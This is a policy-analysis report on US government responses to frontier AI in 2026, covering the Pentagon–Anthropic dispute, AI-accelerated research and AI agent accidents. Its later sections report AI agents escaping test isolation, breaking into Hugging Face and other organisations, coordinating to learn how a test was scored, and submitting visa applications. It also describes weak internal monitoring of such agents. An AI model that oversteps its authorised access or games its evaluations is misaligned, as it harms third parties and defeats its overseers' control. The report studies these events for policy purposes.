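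### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law, not a private company, should govern military operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either of the prohibited uses and noted that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal (Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026)). But he said the department would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions," according to Common Dreams. The department also told the appeals court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

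Anthropic replied that it had never objected to any particular military operation and that its two exceptions had not hindered the military's use of Claude. The first claim is hard to reconcile with evidence that Anthropic had called one potential operation a breach of its terms, although that operation may have been hypothetical. Michael told CNBC that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development, which is hard to reconcile with the appeals court's description of only the two narrower bans.

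If the Pentagon didn't want either use, it could have accepted the limits and lost little, but it may have worried that every other supplier would then ask for its own limits. Anthropic had reason not to rely on the law, because officials can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei gave this as an example of surveillance that the law hasn't caught up with.

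The rules on autonomous weapons can change too. The Pentagon sets them out in a directive, which Trump ordered it to update by early September. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warns that the update could radically change how the United States uses AI in war. A company that agreed to "any lawful use" in February might by October be supporting uses that the department's rules prohibited when the company signed.

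The Pentagon's concern about reliability is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the armed forces.

### The directive of 5 June

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set rules for every AI supplier in response to the dispute, without naming Anthropic. It directs the defense and intelligence agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies, including contracts on which those companies are only subcontractors. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year.

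The directive also told agencies to update their purchasing within 120 days so that they could quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers. They may build their own AI where commercial products don't suit the task. A company that sells to these agencies gives up some control over the copy they use, but the directive gives the agencies no say over the models the company sells to others. A company can also avoid the terms by not selling to the agencies.

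The dispute with Anthropic may have prompted the directive, since its provisions closely fit the dispute. But Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" terms in January, before Anthropic refused, so part of the policy would probably have come anyway.

Observers disagree about whether the directive makes AI policy more cautious. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads it together with the June order on hacking as a turn toward caution. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), objects that the directive only pays lip service to civil liberties. Both readings have some basis, because the directive is strict with suppliers but also calls for agencies to adopt AI faster.

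### Would refusing the military bring nationalization?

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, thinks that refusing military uses would lead to government control. At a technology summit during the dispute, he warned that Silicon Valley could not expect to take "everyone's white collar jobs," refuse to support the military and still avoid the nationalization of its technology, Futurism reports. He argues that if an industry puts many voters out of work and also refuses to help with defense, few people in either party will protect it.

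Karp has a financial interest, since Palantir earns money from military work. His warning has no date, so the events of 2026 can't refute it, but they don't support it either. Anthropic refused during a war, and no official is known to have proposed taking it over. Sam Altman of OpenAI said around the same time that it might be better if AGI were a government project, but that this didn't seem very likely "on the current trajectory."

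Michael, who had pushed for the designation of Anthropic, opposes government ownership. When asked on 16 September whether the government should take stakes in the big AI companies, he said, "I hope not," and argued against nationalizing them, according to BOL News. He would rather enforce existing laws when a product causes harm than regulate it in advance.

In October Emil Michael took a harder line on companies that don't cooperate. By then he was a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, responsible for its relations with the labs and for incident reporting. He said export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and that the government could also restrict foreigners' use of a technology or turn to the Justice Department (Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

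These two positions are compatible. The government would leave ownership of the companies unchanged and penalize them for refusing its requests. This is close to soft nationalization, although Michael is unlikely to call it that. The government would gain influence without having to run the companies or pay for them.

Michael also likes American open models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. If the Pentagon had a model's weights on its own computers, it wouldn't need the developer's permission for each use, and the developer couldn't switch the model off. He concedes that none of these models has reached the frontier yet.

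### Was it control or exclusion?

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic in February and March, and exclusion is not on the five-degree scale. The department gained no power over the company's staff, sites or research, and it gave up a supplier it was still using in a war. Anthropic could train and sell what it liked. It says the designation cost it billions in lost business, but its November share sale raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised by going public.

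Exclusion can still be an attempt at control. If Anthropic had dropped its two limits to end the ban, the government would have changed how a private company's model may be used. The case could also influence other companies. Anthropic argues that the appeals court's decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

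The June ban on foreign access went much further than the exclusion. Michael says the government asked Anthropic to withdraw a model after learning that someone had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic refused, he says, and was under export controls within two hours. Nobody has independently confirmed this account, and Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. If Michael is right, a refusal brought conditions like those of degree 3 within a day. But Anthropic would have been refusing to withdraw a product from the public, not refusing to supply the armed forces.

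The two episodes also differ in which companies the government could threaten. A lab that doesn't want defense work has little to fear from losing it, but every leading lab has foreign customers it could lose.

### Did other companies give the Pentagon what it wanted?

The Pentagon found other suppliers. It announced a deal with OpenAI within hours of the designation, and by May seven companies had agreed to put their models on its classified networks. Toh and Mullins say these deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models.

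The Pentagon still faces limits on how it uses OpenAI's technology, if the company's description of its contracts is accurate. On 8 July, the day Hegseth's 180 days ran out, OpenAI published principles under which its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound much like those Anthropic lost its contracts for defending.

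One possible explanation is that the Pentagon objects less to a written promise than to limits trained into the model. Officers can judge for themselves whether they are complying with a contract, but a model may refuse on its own. Michael said in his October interview that he wouldn't allow Claude in the Pentagon as long as Anthropic's moral principles were built into it. But other companies also train their models to refuse some requests. Lin's ruling suggests a simpler explanation, that the government wanted to make an example of a company that had publicly defied it.

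Replacing Claude also took longer than the planned 180 days, which ended in early September. On 11 September the department was still moving classified work to other companies' models and hoped to finish by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). In late October Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities," which leaves room for other uses. He had said in May that the government was handling Mythos separately because of its ability to find software flaws.

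### Did forecasters expect a refusal?

A company's refusal to work with the armed forces gets little attention in most of the forecasts covered earlier. Aschenbrenner expects the labs to cooperate more or less voluntarily, and in *AI 2027* OpenBrain accepts one set of contract terms after another.

The Cairo Review comes closest, because its trigger is armed forces depending on frontier models and wanting to override the companies' rules. But it was published in June 2026, after the dispute had begun, so it gets less credit for foresight. Karp explicitly named refusal as a trigger, but he was also commenting on a dispute already underway, and he expected the government to choose nationalization rather than exclusion, which it chose.

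The earlier forecasters may have missed this because they imagined one company well ahead of the rest, or a single merged project. The government could exclude Anthropic only because OpenAI, Google and others sold models of similar quality. If one company were a year ahead, the Pentagon would lose far more by banning it and have a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act. The same would be true if all the leading labs refused together.

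The wartime takeover of radio also looks less like a precedent after 2026. The Navy took over private stations in 1917 partly because it couldn't buy the same service elsewhere. During the war with Iran, the Pentagon could, and it kept using Claude while it arranged the switch. But the war helped the government in court. In April, the appeals judges weighed Anthropic's financial losses against interference with military purchasing "during an active military conflict" and sided with the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

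## What if AI speeds up its own development?

AI models now do much of the work of building their successors at OpenAI and Anthropic. An outside study in autumn 2026 estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of this help. Some forecasters expect security agencies to intervene once AI dominates AI research, because one company or country could then pull far ahead within months. So far, companies and their staff have asked for government action because of research automation, but it is not a stated reason for any of the federal measures described in earlier sections.

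### The progress multiplier

*AI 2027* expresses how much AI speeds up AI research and development (R&D) as an "AI R&D progress multiplier." At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier accounts for everything that takes time in research, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

The multiplier applies only to improvements in training methods, which account for about half of AI progress in the scenario. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which continues at its normal rate. A multiplier of 1.5 therefore makes overall progress about 1.25 times as fast, and a multiplier of 10 makes it roughly five times as fast.

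Even very good AI programmers may raise the multiplier only a little. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time spent on a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast. Coding then takes 4% of the original time, but the other work still takes 60%, so the whole project is only about 1.6 times as fast. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gets the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, and its multiplier rises only to 4.

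A high multiplier would also be temporary. If research at the ordinary pace would run out of improvements in five to ten years, a company working 100 times as fast would run out in about 18 to 37 days.

### From faster research to state control

A lead of a few months could become militarily decisive. A rival two months behind is missing three months' worth of ordinary research on training methods at a multiplier of 1.5, and 20 months' worth at a multiplier of 10. Defense officials in *AI 2027* wonder whether a six-month lead in AI hacking could leave an opponent defenseless. Nobody knows if it could, but officials who thought so would want to guard the lead with clearances and limits on release (degree 3), or give the leading company its competitors' chips (degree 4).

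When a model can speed up AI research, its weights also become more valuable to steal. In *AI 2027*, China could increase its research speed by nearly 50% just by stealing Agent-1, a fairly early model.

The strongest models may also stay inside the company. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, mainly to concentrate on research and partly because the model is dangerous. Britain's AI institute has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but OpenBrain has defined "deployment" as release to outsiders, so the institute doesn't learn about Agent-2.

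The voluntary US framework of August 2026 leaves a similar gap. If officials learned that a company had been using a much stronger model internally for six months, they might demand to test every internal model or put their own staff on site. The Cairo Review predicts this kind of reaction.

### How much of the research does AI do?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads," Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It did none of the work at level 5.

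IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the contribution levels. If Claude tends to overrate its own part, the reported 26% share of internal AI research and development led by Claude is too high. This bias would matter less for the rise since February, provided that Anthropic rated both months the same way.

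OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of their own. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

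eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio of 3.1 counts the work OpenAI hands to agents, not the researchers they could replace. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities.

Anthropic has found a similar limit. Its agents have worked more total hours than its people since March 2026, but they spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

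Some evidence suggests that AI could take over more of the planning too. The Institute for Progress describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models had to propose and test their own ideas for solving an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar five to seven days. The experiment covered only one problem, which people had chosen.

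### Has progress become faster?

These figures show how much work AI does, but the case for state control depends on how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's estimates have been cautious. In August it said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. A staff survey that Anthropic relied on had a small sample, among other faults. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

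METR then got much closer access, working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed staff and saw results from unreleased models and data on training and computing power. It found that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports a speedup of 1.9 times since October 2025 on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results. Growth in computing power did not explain the speedup. METR attributed about 80% of it to AI's help with research, though it was very unsure of that share.

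As a rough estimate, if AI accounts for 80% of the gain, it alone makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If better training methods are half of all progress, as in *AI 2027*, the figure would be about 2.4. METR's range is so wide that the true figure could easily be 1.5 or 4. The earlier period that METR used for comparison also already included some help from AI.

METR gives several reasons for caution. Anthropic's index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster than it is. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, to keep it from competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than usual.

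Independent tests have not confirmed the speedup. The Institute for Progress notes that, as of August, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in AI ability. This may be compatible with METR's finding, because METR studied one company up to October and could see results from models that outsiders couldn't test. But if the speedup is real, it should appear in Epoch AI's data once those models are released.

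A multiplier of about 2 would be close to the schedule in *AI 2027*, which projects 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. It would not mean that AI was improving itself without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, though it saw signs that independent work by AI could soon matter more.

### How would officials learn of a jump?

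In *AI 2027*, only a few dozen US officials know the full abilities of Agent-2 in January 2027, though Chinese spies inside OpenBrain know them too. OpenBrain keeps the executive branch informed because only it can stop the company, and because officials might find out anyway and be displeased. Most of the government still underestimates how fast AI is improving.

Real officials have several possible sources of information, but most of them depend on the company's cooperation.

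| Source | What existed by late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company briefings and testing | Voluntary agreements and the August framework | The company chooses what to show, and the framework covers models close to release |
| Published company figures | Reports from Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company designs its own measures |
| Embedded evaluators | METR's study at Anthropic, and Anthropic's plan to take in several organizations | They are not officials, and the company can limit what they publish |
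| Reporting laws | California's SB 53, with New York's RAISE Act due to take effect in January 2027 | Neither requires disclosures specific to automated research |
| Whistleblowers | Protection under SB 53 in some cases | An employee has to recognize the danger and take the risk of reporting it |
| Intelligence collection | Spying on foreign AI programs | It is aimed at foreign companies, not American ones |

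Briefings have worked at least once, when AI companies told the government about their discoveries in cryptography, including one by an unreleased Claude model. But a company would want help with a discovery that affects the whole internet. A company that had just doubled its research speed might prefer to keep quiet, since the news would help competitors and could bring more government scrutiny.

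Embedded evaluators would probably notice a jump in AI progress before anyone else outside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give them access comparable to its own employees'. How much this helps the government depends on whether the evaluators' agreements let them warn officials directly. If they can't, and Anthropic can remove their most useful evidence from reports to the government, officials would learn little more than the public.

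Two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, require companies to publish safety frameworks that cover models they use only internally. But the Institute for Progress points out that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internally used model got onto the open internet and hacked other companies.

Two bills in Congress would go further. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require a report when an internal model has shown, without being prompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would make developers send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Under both bills, the government would receive this information without waiting for a public release.

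Employees can go public if they think a company is hiding something. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." His post drew wide attention, but it was a general warning and did not reveal a particular model. SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that the work creates a catastrophic danger, but this may be hard to judge when the only sign is faster research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from 2025, would strengthen this protection.

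The Institute for Progress wants the NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the FBI to form a joint organization to spy on Chinese technology companies and warn leaders when Chinese AI development poses an imminent risk. The agencies couldn't spy as freely on American companies, so the government might discover a jump in AI progress at a Chinese company before one at an American company.

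The company might also be slow to notice. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Its monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their work each week for closer automated review, and only about 50 of those reached a person.

### What have companies and staff asked the government to do?

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June, the same day as the executive order on hacking. It warns that policymakers have "limited visibility" into progress toward recursive self-improvement and says that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. OpenAI wants Congress to strengthen CAISI, the civilian testing center, and eventually require it to test the most capable models before release. Under this proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a company could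 release its model if CAISI missed its deadline.

Because tests before release would miss internal models, OpenAI also proposes regular assessments by CAISI-certified organizations. The assessors would examine models used inside the company and progress toward self-improvement. CAISI would receive the results and work out with national security agencies how to respond. Security agencies would gain information and some influence, while a civilian office remained in charge.

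OpenAI would benefit from parts of this plan. A federal law would replace the state laws on the same risks, and the government would have no power to stop a launch. But the assessments would expose OpenAI's most sensitive research to outsiders, so the plan is not simply a way to avoid oversight.

Also in June, Anthropic called for a global way to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development and verify that everyone is complying. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They claimed that companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would pose serious risks.

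The Institute for Progress examined the letter and found evidence of rapid progress toward full automation, but much less evidence about how far this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It also thought "pacing" was too vague. In its own version, experts would first set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research or useful products. In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted only about 6% of its AI R&D computing power to safety work, though safety research often needs less computing power than training a frontier model.

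The appeals became more urgent in September. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman and Jensen Huang argued that companies could pace AI safely on their own.

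A slowdown could give security agencies more to do, although none of these appeals is a call for them to take over. The United States would want to know whether China was keeping to an agreement. The Institute for Progress thinks governments would currently need intrusive methods to check, such as large-scale inspections, and wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to independently monitor other countries' AI computing.

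A slowdown might also require more control over companies than its supporters expect. On 7 August OpenAI imposed stricter security on its Astra model. The following week, the computing power its researchers used for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but their use of other models rose enough to make up about 85% of the drop. OpenAI thinks researchers probably moved some of their work to models without the new limits. If a government restricted a single model, much of the research could therefore continue on another. To slow research as a whole, the government would have to influence how a company uses all its chips, which is close to degree 4.

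### Has any official step followed?

There is little sign that research automation prompted any of the federal steps covered so far. The June order, the directive on military suppliers and the export controls on Anthropic all dealt with other matters. The two bills in Congress address internal models, and one names research automation, but neither had advanced past introduction.

The Super Intelligence Force is the most likely exception, because Trump created it a few weeks after Amodei's essay and Anthropic's 26% figure. But the timing alone doesn't show that they prompted it, and Trump's response to Amodei makes it unlikely that he created the force to slow research.

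One obstacle is that officials have no agreed test for research automation. For hacking, they can set a threshold and test whether a model passes it, but no one has established what should happen when AI leads 26% of a company's research, or 60%. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop measures of research automation urgently, but the Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million a year, about eight times its present budget.

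A model that could do most of an AI company's research would probably also exceed the NSA's threshold for hacking ability, if the company submitted it for testing. *AI 2027* notes that training a model to write code on its own also makes it a good hacker.

The lack of a response so far is weak evidence that research automation won't trigger national-security control, because even the top of METR's range is far below the multiplier of about 25 at which officials finally act in *AI 2027*.

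## Do accidents with AI agents bring security agencies in?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into computers that belonged to other companies. In October, President Trump put the head of US intelligence in charge of a new AI task force. These accidents probably contributed to the decision, though Trump and his officials mostly gave other reasons. By early December the task force had obtained promises from companies and was working on a system for reporting accidents, but had no known power to punish a company that ignored it.

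### Focusing events

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden event that draws officials' attention to a problem. John Kingdon used the term in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how the US government decides what to work on. He argued that problems, proposed policies and political moods develop largely separately, and that a policy is most likely to be adopted when all three come together, which he called a policy window. A disaster can open one briefly, so officials tend to adopt a proposal that already exists.

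Thomas Birkland tested the idea in *After Disaster* (1997), which compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, is harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, is concentrated on a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. An organized community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to promote its proposals, while hurricanes had few such advocates despite the damage they did.

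The Exxon Valdez oil spill shows how an accident can end a long delay in passing a law. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. The spill gave members a reason to settle a dispute over bills they already knew well.

An accident with an AI agent could give security agencies a reason to get involved, because a break-in by an agent can look like a foreign attack. Defenders may detect an intruder in a network and not learn for days who is responsible. An intelligence agency that mistook an accident for a Chinese operation might recommend retaliation. Intelligence agencies would therefore want AI companies to report at once when an agent got out of control, and after several accidents they might want to place their own staff at the companies to watch for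 more.

But preventing these accidents mostly requires setting up tests correctly and monitoring agents as they work. Intelligence agencies have no obvious advantage over the labs at this, so accidents give the agencies a better case for getting information than for running the labs.

### What happened in 2026?

In the most serious known accident, from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

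Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during tests.

Some incidents involved government systems, including the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, and the Associated Press reported that the company paused training of its latest models within hours.

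These accidents only partly fit Birkland's definition. They revealed a risk of greater harm, but the known damage was to computer systems, and there are no public reports of deaths. The public also learned of them late, so companies and officials had time to discuss a response first. More than three months passed between Anthropic's first breach and its disclosure, and METR's account of the Hugging Face attack came out six weeks after the event.

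### How did Washington respond?

On 5 August, Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures, the first reported response to the accidents. Lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc," while the companies pitched ideas that would preserve their federal contracts. The day before, the administration had presented its unpublished framework for testing models, which may overlap with the secret measures. If it does, part of this response was already due under the June order on hacking and would have come without the accidents.

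Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a civilian agency that protects consumers and competition, opened inquiries. In September, Senator Josh Hawley began investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed a wider inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the disclosure can't have triggered it.

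In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the parent company of xAI) promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called the agreement morally binding, and iDNES.cz (2026) reports that he stressed self-regulation.

The Accord closely resembles the accounting rules for American listed companies. Congress made those rules much stricter in 2002 after a focusing event, the collapse of the energy company Enron in an accounting scandal. It required executives to certify their companies' accounts, made knowingly false certification a crime, and created a board to inspect auditors. Companies that signed the Accord face no such penalties, and nobody inspects the auditors they choose.

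Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

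### The task force's first case

The task force dealt with an accident before its first official meeting. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said an Anthropic model in testing had submitted visa applications. The task force then told AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their products and fix it immediately. Gold calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

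Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They did not say publicly what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

The visa applications brought a direct warning to the whole industry within days of the task force's creation, even though they seem trivial next to an attack by 700 agents. One explanation is that the model had acted on a government system. Another is that a body whose job was to respond existed in October but not in July. We can't tell from a single case which mattered more.

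At its meeting on 15 October the task force adopted its charter and divided up the work. Channel NewsAsia's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees:

- Michael leads the one on reporting and response. He is to develop ways for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems.
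- Kupor leads the one on critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson leads the one on law enforcement and responsibility.

Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a separate group on carrying out the Accord. David Sacks is in charge of the study of AI risks that the task force commissioned. He was one of the people who called Trump in May to argue against a long review of new models, so his appointment makes it less likely that the study will recommend strict controls.

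The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. But its charter includes the question of whether labs should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards, Hindustan Times reports. Other questions in the charter concern civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027 if they began when the charter was adopted, as Stan reports.

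### The Justice Department's task force

Attorney General Todd Blanche created a separate task force at the Justice Department in a memo dated 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, and absorbed an AI task force from January. Its members include the FBI and the National Security Division, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

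The memo is mainly about people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents, criminal gangs and fraudsters. Protecting American technology from them is a different job from dealing with a company whose own agent has escaped. The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they open an AI case and again before they bring charges or settle, but it does not appear to have a veto. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* predicts that the notices will slow investigations, although the memo says they should not and lets prosecutors skip them in an emergency.

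Accidents became more prominent on 3 December, when the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programs of companies that develop or use AI. Stephen Weiss, a co-chair of the department's task force, said companies should limit what their agents are authorized to do, monitor the agents' effects in real time and welcome independent testing.

Prosecutors look at a company's compliance program when they decide whether to charge it and how heavy a penalty to seek. The guidance could therefore put some pressure on companies to keep voluntary promises. A lab that had promised to hire an auditor and never did might look careless if one of its agents later caused serious damage.

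But the guidance matters only if there was a crime, and an accident may not be one. The main American hacking law punishes people who intentionally break into a computer. If an agent broke into one during a test and nobody at the company had meant it to, prosecutors might have trouble proving intent. A negligence lawsuit would probably be easier to win.

### What did the companies agree to in December?

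Members of the task force met the Accord's signatories on 3 December. According to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House gave these dates:

- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor. It is also to announce how it will put controls in place to keep its models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly.
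- By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls. They will also "aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet and review whether they are keeping to the Accord.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still describes the Accord as nonbinding. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has broken its commitment, since anyone can ask in January who its auditor is. The quality of the audits will be harder to judge, because the companies are writing the standards themselves and an auditor could find a lab fully compliant with weak ones.

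### Did the accidents cause the task force?

Most of the reasons officials gave for creating the Super Intelligence Force were about leading in AI. In his announcement, Trump said the task force should ensure that America continues to lead the world in AI. Clayton said that not being first would increase risks, "particularly from our adversaries," according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Neither statement mentions an accident.

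The task force's assignments are better evidence. Townhall reports that it will review how agencies learn about AI breaches, hacks and other failures, and recommend how the government could respond better. The committee on reporting has the job one would expect after the Hugging Face attack. Other assignments, including biological risks, agriculture, the water supply and the effects of AI on jobs, have little to do with agents.

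Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reports that Trump had said he would establish an AI task force a month before he announced it, which would date that promise to early September. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their break-ins, and METR had published its account of the Hugging Face attack. Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown appeared on 12 September, and OpenAI disclosed the probes of government websites later that month. If Mint's date is roughly right, neither the essay nor the disclosure of the probes can explain the promise, though both may have influenced what the task force became.

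Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is harder to separate from the accidents because it happened at about the same time as Trump's promise. His warning was also persuasive in large part because people had just read about the break-ins.

Rivalry with China explains the task force's emphasis on leadership better than it explains its timing, since the rivalry was just as strong in the spring. The November midterm elections, then weeks away, are a more plausible alternative explanation. NDTV describes widespread alarm about job losses, the cost of data centers and the possibility of losing control of AI. A task force let Trump show voters he was acting without accepting the regulation he opposed. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or was a public relations exercise.

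The accidents also mattered through the election, because they were part of what alarmed voters. Without them, Trump might still have created a task force before the election, but it would probably have paid less attention to reporting. The accidents were probably a trigger for the reporting work and one of several causes of the task force. The link is clearest for the October warning, which the visa incident prompted directly.

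Kingdon's account also helps explain why the response was so mild. The accidents opened a policy window, and the proposal that was easiest to adopt went through. Stricter proposals were already available by July. The AI Incident Reporting Act, for example, had been before Congress since June, but it needed votes there and a president willing to sign it, while self-regulation needed only the agreement of six companies and Trump.

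### Does it matter that an intelligence chief is in charge?

Clayton's appointment makes it easier for security agencies to gain influence. He can bring secret intelligence into discussions of AI policy and keep parts of those discussions secret. Michael, a Pentagon official, is designing the system for reporting accidents. If the reports come to him, the Defense Department may learn about a dangerous new ability before any civilian regulator does.

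But Clayton's background and plans suggest he would use civilian methods. He is a former federal prosecutor and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the accounting rules that the Accord resembles. He expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has mentioned the commission and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as models for managing risk. He also told CNBC that any enforcement would go through the FTC or the Justice Department. The director of national intelligence has no general power to regulate American companies.

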